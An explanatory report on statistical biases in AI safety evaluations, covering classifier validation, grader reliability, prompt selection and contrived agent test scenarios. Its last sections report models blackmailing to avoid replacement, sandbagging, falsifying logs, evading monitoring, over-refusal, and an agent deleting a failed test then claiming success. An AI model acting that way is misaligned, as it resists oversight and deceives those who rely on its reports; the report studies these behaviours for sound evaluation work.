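A developer who checks a harm classifier on requests for bomb instructions and requests for cake recipes is running a case-control study. Real conversations also include harmful requests in innocent language and innocent requests that sound alarming. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same concern about AI systems that read medical scans. Developers often validate these systems first on case-control samples, which leave out conditions that resemble the disease.

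In an invented example, classifier X catches 99% of blatant harm and 60% of ambiguous harm, while classifier Y catches 96% and 75%.

| | Blatant harm | Ambiguous harm | Mix of 90% blatant, 10% ambiguous | Mix of 20% blatant, 80% ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of X | 99% | 60% | 95% | 68% |
| Sensitivity of Y | 96% | 75% | 94% | 79% |

On a test set where 90% of the harmful requests are blatant, X has a sensitivity of about 95% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%) and narrowly beats Y. If most harmful requests in real use are ambiguous, X misses almost a third of all harmful requests and Y is clearly better.

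The choice of harmless examples can also bias estimates. XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals, contains safe requests that look dangerous, along with unsafe ones for contrast. A model's refusal rate on those safe requests probably overstates how often it refuses ordinary users, much as the smear's false-alarm rate in the referral clinic would overstate the rate in screening. Because easy negatives make a detector look too good and deliberately hard ones make it look too bad, evaluators should report results for each separately.

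Excluding disputed cases makes a test easier too. Ultrasound for leg clots had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89% in a study that enrolled consecutive patients, while other studies that did not reported nearly perfect accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those other studies may have left out complex patients or ambiguous scans. They recommend counting every indeterminate result as an error. In a meta-analysis of heart scans, this rule gave an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 under other rules, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Likewise, an evaluator who keeps only the examples that all the human labellers agreed on removes many of the cases a grader is most likely to get wrong.

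### How far AI graders can be trusted

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much a grader's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. Six models each responded to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply each version to every response.

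The share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from surface wording in the grader's prompt, such as calling the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist", rather than from asking it to judge the response claim by claim.

The disagreement was concentrated in copyright prompts, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all because the grader found no harmful responses to those prompts. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably dispute whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. A benchmark without copyright prompts would have made the grader look much more consistent.

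The study had no human labels, so it measures disagreement rather than accuracy. But 13.3% and 37.5% can't both be DeepSeek V3's real rate on these responses, so at least one version of the instructions was off by 12 points or more. Large differences between models remained under every version. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest rate, but GLM-5, another Chinese model, was above Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine of the 12 versions, below it under two and level with it under one.

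Zhang also summarises two studies that changed the responses instead of the instructions. Eiras and colleagues found that small changes in style could raise a grader's miss rate for harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Schwinn and colleagues found that graders performed nearly at chance on responses produced under adversarial attack. These results are more worrying than the disagreement over copyright because evaluators often use graders to count successful attacks, and a grader checked only on responses to plain requests may fail on responses to attacks.

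Refusal tests treat the model itself as the detector: it should refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities in 13 models by varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. They calculated two quantities:

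d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

System prompts that emphasised refusal gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for those that emphasised answering, and the shift was in the same direction for all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. If d′ stayed at 2.4, close to the averages that Gupta and Tanwisuth report, that shift in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would see the first change and might call it better detection. (The three most advanced models in the study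 answered only about 30 requests each, so their individual results are imprecise.)

### When harm is rare

Even if a classifier's sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere, its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, would depend on how common harm is. Suppose a classifier has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. On a test set of 10,000 cases, half of them harmful, it produces 4,750 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 99% of its flags are correct. In real use, perhaps one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, the classifier would then flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

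A case-control study can't measure this value directly, because the investigator sets the ratio of cases to controls. For half the flags in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. An evaluator would need tens of thousands of harmless conversations that resemble real ones to confirm a rate that low.

The share of flagged cases is also a poor estimate of how common harm is, as *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) points out for diseases. In the example the classifier flags 1.01% of conversations, about 100 times the true rate of harm. An evaluator can correct for this. The flagged share equals sensitivity × harm rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − harm rate), and solving for the harm rate gives

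harm rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.010094 − 0.01) / 0.94, or one in 10,000, which is right. But the correction needs a very accurate false-alarm rate, and a spectrum effect of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to ruin the estimate. If the false-alarm rate is 1% on the validation set but 1.1% in real conversations, the formula gives a harm rate of 0.12%, about 12 times too high. If the rate in real conversations is 0.9%, the formula gives a negative harm rate.

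Graders are therefore more trustworthy on hard prompts in one respect. If a model fails on 10% of them, the same classifier flags 10.4%, and a small error in its false-alarm rate hardly changes the estimate. OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.05% for one kind of violation in ordinary use. At that rate, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every real failure. An evaluator who moves from hard prompts to a representative sample needs a much more specific grader, or people to check what it flags.

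### Harms that nobody checks

Checking a classifier's flags removes false alarms, but reviewers who read only the flagged conversations never find the harms it missed. Every harmful case they know about is one the classifier caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Doctors call this verification bias, which arises in medicine when patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive examination. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

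Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the problem with an invented cancer-screening programme that scans 500 people. Doctors then take biopsies from most people with abnormal scans but few with normal ones.

| | People scanned | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
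| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Begg and Greenes devised a correction that groups people by scan result and applies the cancer rate among those biopsied to everyone in the group. Biopsies found cancer in two-thirds of those tested after an abnormal scan and one in eight of those tested after a normal scan. Applying these rates gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, which lowers its sensitivity to 57%. The correction also raises its specificity from 58% to 91%.

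Corrections this large also occur in real studies. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of a heart scan in which the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised estimated specificity from 13% to 67%.

For a harm classifier, let n₁ be the number of flagged conversations and p₁ the harmful share of those that reviewers checked, with n₂ and p₂ for the unflagged ones. Then

corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

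The method assumes that the decision to check a conversation depends only on whether the classifier flagged it. If reviewers open unflagged conversations mainly after users complain, p₂ will be too high and the corrected sensitivity too low. If they read only English while most missed harms are in other languages, the corrected sensitivity will be too high. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues) points out that the data can't be used to test this assumption, because the information that would reveal a violation is missing. The paper recommends recording whatever might influence the decision to check, such as a conversation's language, so that statistical methods can account for it.

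When the assumption holds, the positive predictive value needs no correction. Reviewers can measure how many flags are wrong by reading a random sample of flagged conversations, but they learn nothing about the harms the classifier missed.

A developer might try to save money by sending the conversations a classifier flags to human experts and having a cheaper AI model check the rest. A study of a physical test for elbow fractures used a similar arrangement, in which patients with a positive result were supposed to have an X-ray and those with a negative one a telephone call. Some patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these to estimate the test's accuracy against X-rays alone, and found that a negative result ruled out a fracture less reliably than the original study had reported. An AI checker could cause a worse error if it missed the same harms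 as the classifier, because it would then confirm them as harmless.

Even if the assumption holds, the correction is unstable when reviewers find few misses. In the screening example, finding two cancers after a normal scan instead of five would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

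Harm in AI conversations can be rarer still. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier has a true sensitivity of 95% and misses 5 harmful conversations among the nearly 990,000 it doesn't flag. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations would almost certainly find no harm and estimate a sensitivity of 100%. About once in 200 attempts, they would find one harmful conversation, which the formula would scale up to 990 misses, for an estimated sensitivity of about 9%. Random checks of unflagged conversations satisfy the assumption, but the reviewers would have to read about 200,000 to expect to find one miss.

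## Choosing prompts by how earlier models answered them

Evaluators often build a new test from prompts they have already used, keeping those on which an earlier model failed or those on which earlier models differed most. Either rule gives a short, demanding test, but the results then depend partly on which earlier models the evaluators used.

### Retesting prompts that failed once

Suppose an evaluator runs model A once on each of 100,000 prompts and keeps the ones it fails on. Suppose also that its chance of failure varies across prompts according to a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, a standard way to describe a spread of probabilities. The mean of a Beta(α, β) distribution is α/(α + β), so model A fails 0.1/10, or 1%, of the time on average. About two-thirds of the prompts have a failure chance below one in a thousand, and a few are much riskier.

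The evaluator keeps about 1,000 prompts. Observing one failure adds 1 to the α of a Beta distribution, so the failure chances of the kept prompts follow Beta(1.1, 9.9), which has a mean of 1.1/11, or 10%. If model A is run on these prompts again, it will fail on about 100 of them. Its failure rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 10%, although the model hasn't changed. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. Some of the kept prompts are risky, but on many others the failure was mostly bad luck.

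Model B also fails 1% of the time, but its failures are unrelated to A's. For B, the kept prompts are no different from a random sample, so it fails on about 10 of the 1,000 and looks ten times safer than A. Even model C, which fails twice as often as A overall, would look five times safer than A if its failures were unrelated to A's.

| | Failure rate on all prompts | Failure rate on the kept prompts |
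|---|---|---|
| Model A, original answers | 1% | 100% |
| Model A, new answers | 1% | 10% |
| Model B, unrelated failures | 1% | 1% |
| Model C, unrelated failures | 2% | 2% |

The covariance identity from the start of this report gives the general result. A prompt on which A is twice as likely to fail is twice as likely to enter the test, so its over-representation is A's failure chance on that prompt divided by A's mean rate. For any model B,

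B's rate on the kept prompts = B's true rate + Cov(r_A, r_B) / A's true rate

where r_A and r_B are the two models' failure chances on each prompt. When B is model A itself, the covariance is the variance of A's failure chances. That is 0.0009 here, which gives 0.01 + 0.0009/0.01, or 10%. Real models usually share some weaknesses. If B had the same failure chances as A on a random half of the prompts and unrelated ones on the rest, it would fail on 5.5% of the kept prompts and look nearly twice as safe as A.

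Developers also sensibly keep failed prompts to check whether they have fixed a problem. But a model that fails a prompt 10% of the time will pass the next run 90% of the time without any fix. A developer would need 29 passes in a row before the probability of getting them without a fix fell below 5%.

Keeping the prompts that earlier models failed also keeps prompts where the grader mistook a safe response for a failure. On the 100,000 prompts, a grader as accurate as the earlier classifier, with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 950 real failures and 990 safe responses, so more than half of the kept prompts would be errors. If the grader consistently misjudges certain topics, it will also wrongly mark later models as failing the prompts on those topics.

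### OpenAI's hard prompts

OpenAI selects prompts this way for its hard test set, Production Benchmarks. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the conversations as representative of production data, but also said that OpenAI had designed the set to be more challenging. A reader could easily have taken the error rates as estimates for ordinary use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was clearer. It stated, as the GPT-6 Astra card later did, that the set targets existing models' weak points and that its error rates do not describe average traffic.

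OpenAI scores earlier models using their latest versions, so it does not appear to compare a new model with the answers used to select the prompts. That avoids the false drop from 100% to 10%. The gap between 10% and 1% could remain if one of the compared models supplied the failures, but OpenAI says only that the failures came from its existing models.

This bias favours new models, so a worse score from a new model is stronger evidence than a better one. On the hard set, GPT-5's fast version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI judged the sexual content failures to be low in severity. If prompts had been chosen partly because GPT-4o failed on them, that would have made GPT-4o look worse, so selection is unlikely to explain these results.

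OpenAI's test of gender bias uses more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers. It compares a model's responses to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's score by 10 to estimate the bias in typical use.

That correction assumes the prompts are ten times harder for every model. In the invented example, dividing by 10 correctly turns model A's 10% into 1%, but it gives 0.1% for model B, a tenth of the true rate. GPT-5.4 probably shares some of GPT-4o-mini's biases, so its error is likely to be smaller than model B's, but the correction would still tend to make the newer model look less biased than it is.

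### Filtering with one model and testing another

Researchers noticed this problem before chatbots were common. Language models had begun to match or exceed human scores on standard tests, so some test builders used a model to remove the easy examples, a method called adversarial filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined how this filtering affected comparisons between models.

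Phang and colleagues used a filtering algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of random subsets of the training data, removes the test examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the examples that remain. The researchers filtered four language-understanding tests this way with each of 18 models, then scored separately trained copies of all 18 on every filtered version.

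Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost every model. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also changed from one filter to the next. Some of this was probably noise, since a few examples could change a model's rank once the scores were so close.

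When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained base, the general-purpose network that developers train further for a particular task, almost all of the tested models fell several places in the ranking. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model rose. Noise does not explain this pattern, because chance alone would have moved some mid-ranked models up.

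Hand-written tests showed signs of the same effect. For one dataset, people wrote examples in three rounds, each intended to fool a particular model. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large, the target in two of the rounds, scored well below chance on those two, while most other models scored near chance. There were too few datasets of this kind for a firm conclusion.

Filtering also kept more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed. These could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. The equivalent safety test would have too many disputed cases, and a model's score would depend heavily on how the grader reads the policy.

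### Separating regression from real change

When a new model does better on an old model's failures, the gain could come from regression to the mean, from real improvement, or from both. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate these causes using 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The study compared two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 with its successor Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with its successor Qwen 3, and each model answered every question 10 times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points between the Llama versions and by 2.8 between the Qwen versions.

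Cacioli counted a question as changed only if its accuracy moved by more than repeated sampling would explain, and excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining questions, Llama 3 had answered 454 correctly at most 20% of the time. Accuracy rose on 163 of these and fell on none. Llama 3 had answered another 187 correctly at least 80% of the time, and accuracy fell on 105 of these and rose on none. An evaluator who kept only the questions Llama 3 usually got wrong would have seen a large improvement and none of the losses. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because accuracy on a question answered correctly 10% of the time can fall by at most 10 percentage points.

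The 10-answer scores were highly repeatable (their reliability was about 0.97 or more for every model), so most of the movement reflected real differences in which questions each version could answer, rather than luck in sampling. Models A and B in the invented example differ in the same way, so one can do better on the other's failures without being better overall.

Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted to check whether chance could produce so many changes. For Llama, 95% of the shuffles produced no more than 229 changes in each direction, while the actual data had 321 improvements and 270 declines. The evidence was weaker for Qwen, whose 306 improvements only just exceeded the threshold of 299 and whose 254 declines fell below it.

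Cacioli also points out that Llama got worse at physics while Qwen got worse at law, and argues that regression to the mean would not cause declines in different subjects for different model families. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because if Llama 3 happened to be strong in physics and Qwen 2.5 in law, those subjects would contain more questions on which the models' scores could fall.

Much larger models show a similar mixture of gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 50 fresh answers to each of 900 questions from each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared every pair of models on three benchmarks, and all nine comparisons included both reliable gains and reliable losses. For example, the average score on a test of following precise instructions fell by 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model did reliably worse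 on 13.3% of the prompts and reliably better on 6.7%. A test made only from prompts that GPT-5.5 failed would have captured many of the gains and missed many of the losses.

Xu and Wu also selected their questions for signal. They screened 11 benchmarks and chose from those where at least 35% of sampled questions got mixed results from at least one model, which ruled out several popular tests. The share of questions that changed, between 12% and 24%, would probably be lower on the excluded tests, which were easier or more uniform. But they left the screening answers out of the analysis, so regression to the mean did not create the changes they report. Both studies measured knowledge and skill rather than safety, and we don't yet know whether safety failures change as much.

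### Keeping the prompts that separate models

Many safety prompts tell an evaluator little about which model is safer, because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails. Item response theory, a method from human testing, offers a way to find the useful ones. Its two-parameter version gives the chance p that a model responds safely to a prompt as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's underlying level of safety and b is the prompt's difficulty, the level at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. An evaluator estimates all three from a table showing which models passed which prompts. The information that a prompt provides about a model's safety level is

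information = a²p(1 − p)

The information a prompt provides is greatest when p is 0.5. At a given p, doubling the prompt's discrimination quadruples its information. The standard error of the estimated level is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

Suppose an evaluator chooses 25 prompts with a = 2 and b = 0, and most existing models have levels near 0. Each prompt gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information about such a model, so the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.2. A new model with a level of 2 passes each prompt 98% of the time, so each prompt gives only 0.07 units of information about it. The standard error from the same 25 prompts is then 0.75, nearly four times as large.

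Real benchmarks can run out of difficult items in this way. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a more elaborate item response model to the results of 12 models on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Few items had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had levels well above 3.

Choosing prompts with the information formula also means that a short test's raw failure rate can't be used to estimate the failure rate in real use. A model of average safety will fail about half of the prompts in the example, because the evaluator chose prompts that such models fail half the time. To estimate the model's failure rate on the full benchmark, the evaluator has to use the pattern in how earlier models answered.

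Prompts chosen because they discriminate best among one set of models tend to discriminate less well among others, a form of regression to the mean. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models in half, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and measured those prompts again in the other. With the basic fitting method, the prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Many had separated the first half of the models partly by chance. A method that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

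The small number of models makes this worse. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks have many more items and are taken by far fewer models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI data often departs from the conditions the standard methods were designed for.

Selecting prompts that separate earlier models excludes any prompt on which those models all agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of 5,255 prompts because they lacked usable answers or showed no variation. That makes sense for ranking existing models. But if a new model fails on a prompt that every earlier model handled safely, a test built to separate the earlier models will miss this new kind of failure.

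### When short tests work

Short tests can work well for models similar to those used to calibrate them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that no single measure of safety could summarise the results, partly because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. They therefore built three 25-prompt tests, one each for strictness of refusal, truthfulness and harm that depends on context.

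The prompts were chosen using three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. The rank correlation between results on these prompts and the full results, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.94 for refusal, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size gave 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped much more with truthfulness than with the other two, where the gain was slight.

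An adaptive test, which chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier responses, reached correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 on three of the benchmarks after only about 10 prompts. By 50 prompts, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also found that the benefit of selecting prompts varied widely between benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as selected ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 of 11,435 questions, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

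In both studies, the held-out models were drawn at random from the same collection as the models used to choose the prompts, so the two groups were similar. Developers more often want to test a model that is better than earlier models or different from them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the same prompts will stay informative for future models, and Spagliardi and colleagues describe the item parameters as specific to the models evaluated.

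*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this problem with 11 methods that predict a model's score on each of 19 benchmarks from 50 items. In one set of trials, the old and new models were random draws from the same collection. In another, the old models were the weaker half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error for four of the methods, in percentage points.

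| Method | Old and new models alike | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, with a regression fitted to old models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Selected items, with an item response model | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was much more accurate than a simple average for similar models, but its error was about three times as large for stronger ones. The item response method also lost its advantage for stronger models, but was not nearly as inaccurate as the regression. With 200 items, its error for these models was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average. These are errors in scores, and a method can still rank the new models correctly if it misjudges all their scores by a similar amount.

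The method in the last row held up better because it checks its own predictions. It uses the old models' results to predict how the new model will do on every item, then adds the average difference between the actual and predicted results on the random items:

estimate = mean prediction on all items + mean of (actual − predicted) on the random items

Suppose the predictions imply a 2% failure rate on both the full benchmark and the random items, but the new model fails on 5% of the random items. The estimate adds that 3-point gap to the predicted 2%, giving 5%. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it much, because the evaluator chose the items at random. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage over a simple average was modest for stronger models, and that using 100 random items without predictions beat every method that used 50.

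Earlier models can be a poor guide to a new family of models even if the new family is no stronger. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) reports experiments that left out one family of models at a time. A simpler item response model, applied to random items, matched or beat the plain sample average on tests of law, medicine and mathematics, but did much worse than every other method on a translation test. These mixed results show that it is hard to know in advance whether old models are a good guide to a new one.

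### Making comparisons fairer

Evaluators can remove the crudest error by collecting fresh outputs from every model they compare, including the one whose failures supplied the prompts. They should also run each prompt several times. Cacioli found that using a single answer per question missed 42% of the questions on which Llama had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the changes it did detect were not reliable. In the invented example, model A's measured failure rate on the kept prompts falls from 100% to 10% with fresh outputs. A gap between A and B remains because the prompts were selected from A's failures.

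Pooling prompts from several models' failures reduces that gap. If half of the prompts came from A's failures and half from B's, each model would fail on 10% of the prompts from its own failures and 1% of the others, or 5.5% overall. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of models for the same reason, and advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the models used to build it.

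Newcomers still have an advantage. A third model with a true rate of 1% and unrelated failures would fail on only 1% of the pooled prompts. If ten such models each contributed a tenth of the prompts, each would fail on 1.9%, and a newcomer would look about twice as safe as any of them.

Equal shares can also hide differences between models. Suppose model B fails 2% of the time, with a Beta(0.2, 9.8) spread across prompts. When retested, it will fail on 10.9% of the prompts it failed before and 2% of the prompts A failed, or about 6.5% of a pool with equal shares of each. Model A fails on 5.5% of that pool, so B looks only slightly worse, although it fails twice as often overall. If the evaluator runs both models on the same 100,000 prompts and keeps every failure, B contributes twice as many prompts as A, and the retest rates are about 4% for A and 8% for B, close to the true ratio. This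 would not work as well if one model's failures were much more concentrated on a few prompts than the other's.

The most reliable safeguard is to set aside a random sample of the candidate prompts before filtering them by any model's answers, and to run every new model on it. Model B would fail about 10 of 1,000 random prompts on average, but only one if it were really ten times safer than A. Even this small sample would cast serious doubt on the result from the selected prompts. Evaluators who use short tests can add random prompts for the same purpose, including some that every earlier model passed.

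A random sample represents only the pool it came from, and it must be large when failures are rare. For example, OpenAI used past conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to estimate that 0.047% of GPT-5.4's responses would break its harassment policy.

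## Test environments built to provoke misbehaviour

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as an email account or a code editor. Besides a prompt, a test of an agent needs files for it to read, messages for it to answer and some opportunity for it to misbehave. Evaluators usually invent these, so they can rewrite a single case until a model misbehaves in it, as well as choose among existing cases.

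### Goal conflicts and tempting shortcuts

Many scenarios give the model a reason to break a rule. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI describes one in which the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will prevent its deployment, and the evaluator checks whether it answers badly on purpose. Another gives the model an impossible coding task, and the model can either admit that it can't be done or submit work that falsely claims success.

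One scenario tests whether a model will falsify logs when its instructions push it strongly towards a goal. A version of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and the released model did so in 0.7%. The scenario clearly distinguishes the two versions, but neither figure estimates how often a model would falsify records in real work.

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study is the best-known test built on a goal conflict. According to Anthropic's highlights, reposted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers gave 16 models harmless business goals in fictional companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. They then threatened to replace the model, or changed the fictional company's direction so that it conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the fictional company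 when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal.

The blackmail scenario grew out of an earlier test of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's description, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In the later study, Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic had revised the prompt partly to raise Opus 4's rate of harmful behaviour, although it said it had first observed blackmail without extensive prompt engineering.

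The 96% is therefore a rate for one situation, which the researchers reached by adjusting the scenario to elicit blackmail. In it, the model's goal is threatened, and the model holds compromising information and has no harmless way to avert the threat. Because the researchers refined the scenario on Opus 4, comparisons with the other 15 models are also uneven, as are rankings based on prompts filtered with one of the ranked models.

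### Automated auditors

Revising scenarios by hand is slow, so Anthropic has released two tools that use language models to do it. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target model will deceive its employer. An auditor model then simulates the users and the tools. If the target behaves well, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript for several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 instructions on 14 models.

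Petri selects for whatever makes a particular target misbehave, so two models that start from the same instruction can end up in different situations. Its scores also depend on how long the auditor keeps trying. If each variation of a scenario has a 2% chance of provoking deception, an auditor that tries 30 independent variations will find deception in about 45% of audits, and one that tries 60 will find it in about 70%. An average Petri score is best understood as how much concerning behaviour a given auditor can draw out with a given effort.

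Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures one behaviour at a time. The researcher describes the behaviour. Language models then write scenarios meant to elicit it, play them out with the target model and grade each transcript out of 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

This is a genuine failure rate, but only for the scenarios that one model wrote from one description. A new description, a different scenario writer or a cutoff of 8 could change it. Bloom is better suited than Petri to comparing models because a researcher can run several on the same scenarios, but it is less likely to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to describe.

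### What contrived scenarios say about frequency

Critics of these scenarios point out that an AI system about to be shut down would seldom have access to evidence that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Converting the 96% into a rate of blackmail in real use would require knowing how often agents face all the scenario's conditions at once, and there is no good estimate of that. OpenAI similarly objects that the builders of traditional tests favour contexts in which a misbehaviour has already occurred.

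Anthropic conceded much of this when it published the study. It said that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, and that it had deliberately forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. Its stated aim was to find risky behaviour before it caused damage.

That is a good defence of the study as a test of whether models are capable of blackmail, but any claim based on the result should still state the test conditions. A model that blackmails someone when it has no other way to protect its goal might complain instead if it could reach a manager who would listen.

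Tests built to provoke misbehaviour can also help developers improve a model, even if they don't measure how often it misbehaves. OpenAI built adversarial tests from failures it had observed in a long-running model, and reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. The company rebuilt its monitoring at the same time, so it is harder to tell how much the tests contributed. The tests were also based on real incidents, so their success is weaker evidence that tests based on invented scenarios would help.

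To learn how often agents misbehave, researchers have to study work that wasn't set up as a test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. Agents made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted.

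The impossible coding task therefore provokes a kind of dishonesty that also occurs without provocation. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so other users may encounter this dishonesty more or less often.

### When the test changes the model's behaviour

The selection effects described so far change which cases an evaluator tests, but not the model's chance of failing each one. A contrived scenario can change that chance too, because the model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*).

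Let r_T(x) be the chance that the model fails on case x during a test, and r(x) its chance of failing on the same case in real use. The error in the test rate then has two parts:

**test rate − true rate = Σ q(x) [r_T(x) − r(x)] + Cov(r(x), w(x))**

The covariance is the selection error from the start of this report. An evaluator who knows how over-represented each case is can remove it by dividing each case's contribution by w(x), provided the test includes every kind of case that occurs in real use. That leaves

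reweighted test rate − true rate = Σ p(x) [r_T(x) − r(x)]

The weights correct the proportions of cases, but they contain no information about how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help either.

Suppose that 90% of an agent's real tasks involve only a clear rule, while the other 10% involve a clear rule and a tempting shortcut. The evaluator tests equal numbers of each.

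| How the model behaves | Breaks a clear rule | Takes a tempting shortcut | Test rate | Test rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in real use | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| As if the test is about obeying rules | 0.2% | 4% | 2.1% | 0.58% |
| As if the test is about finishing the task | 3% | 40% | 21.5% | 6.7% |

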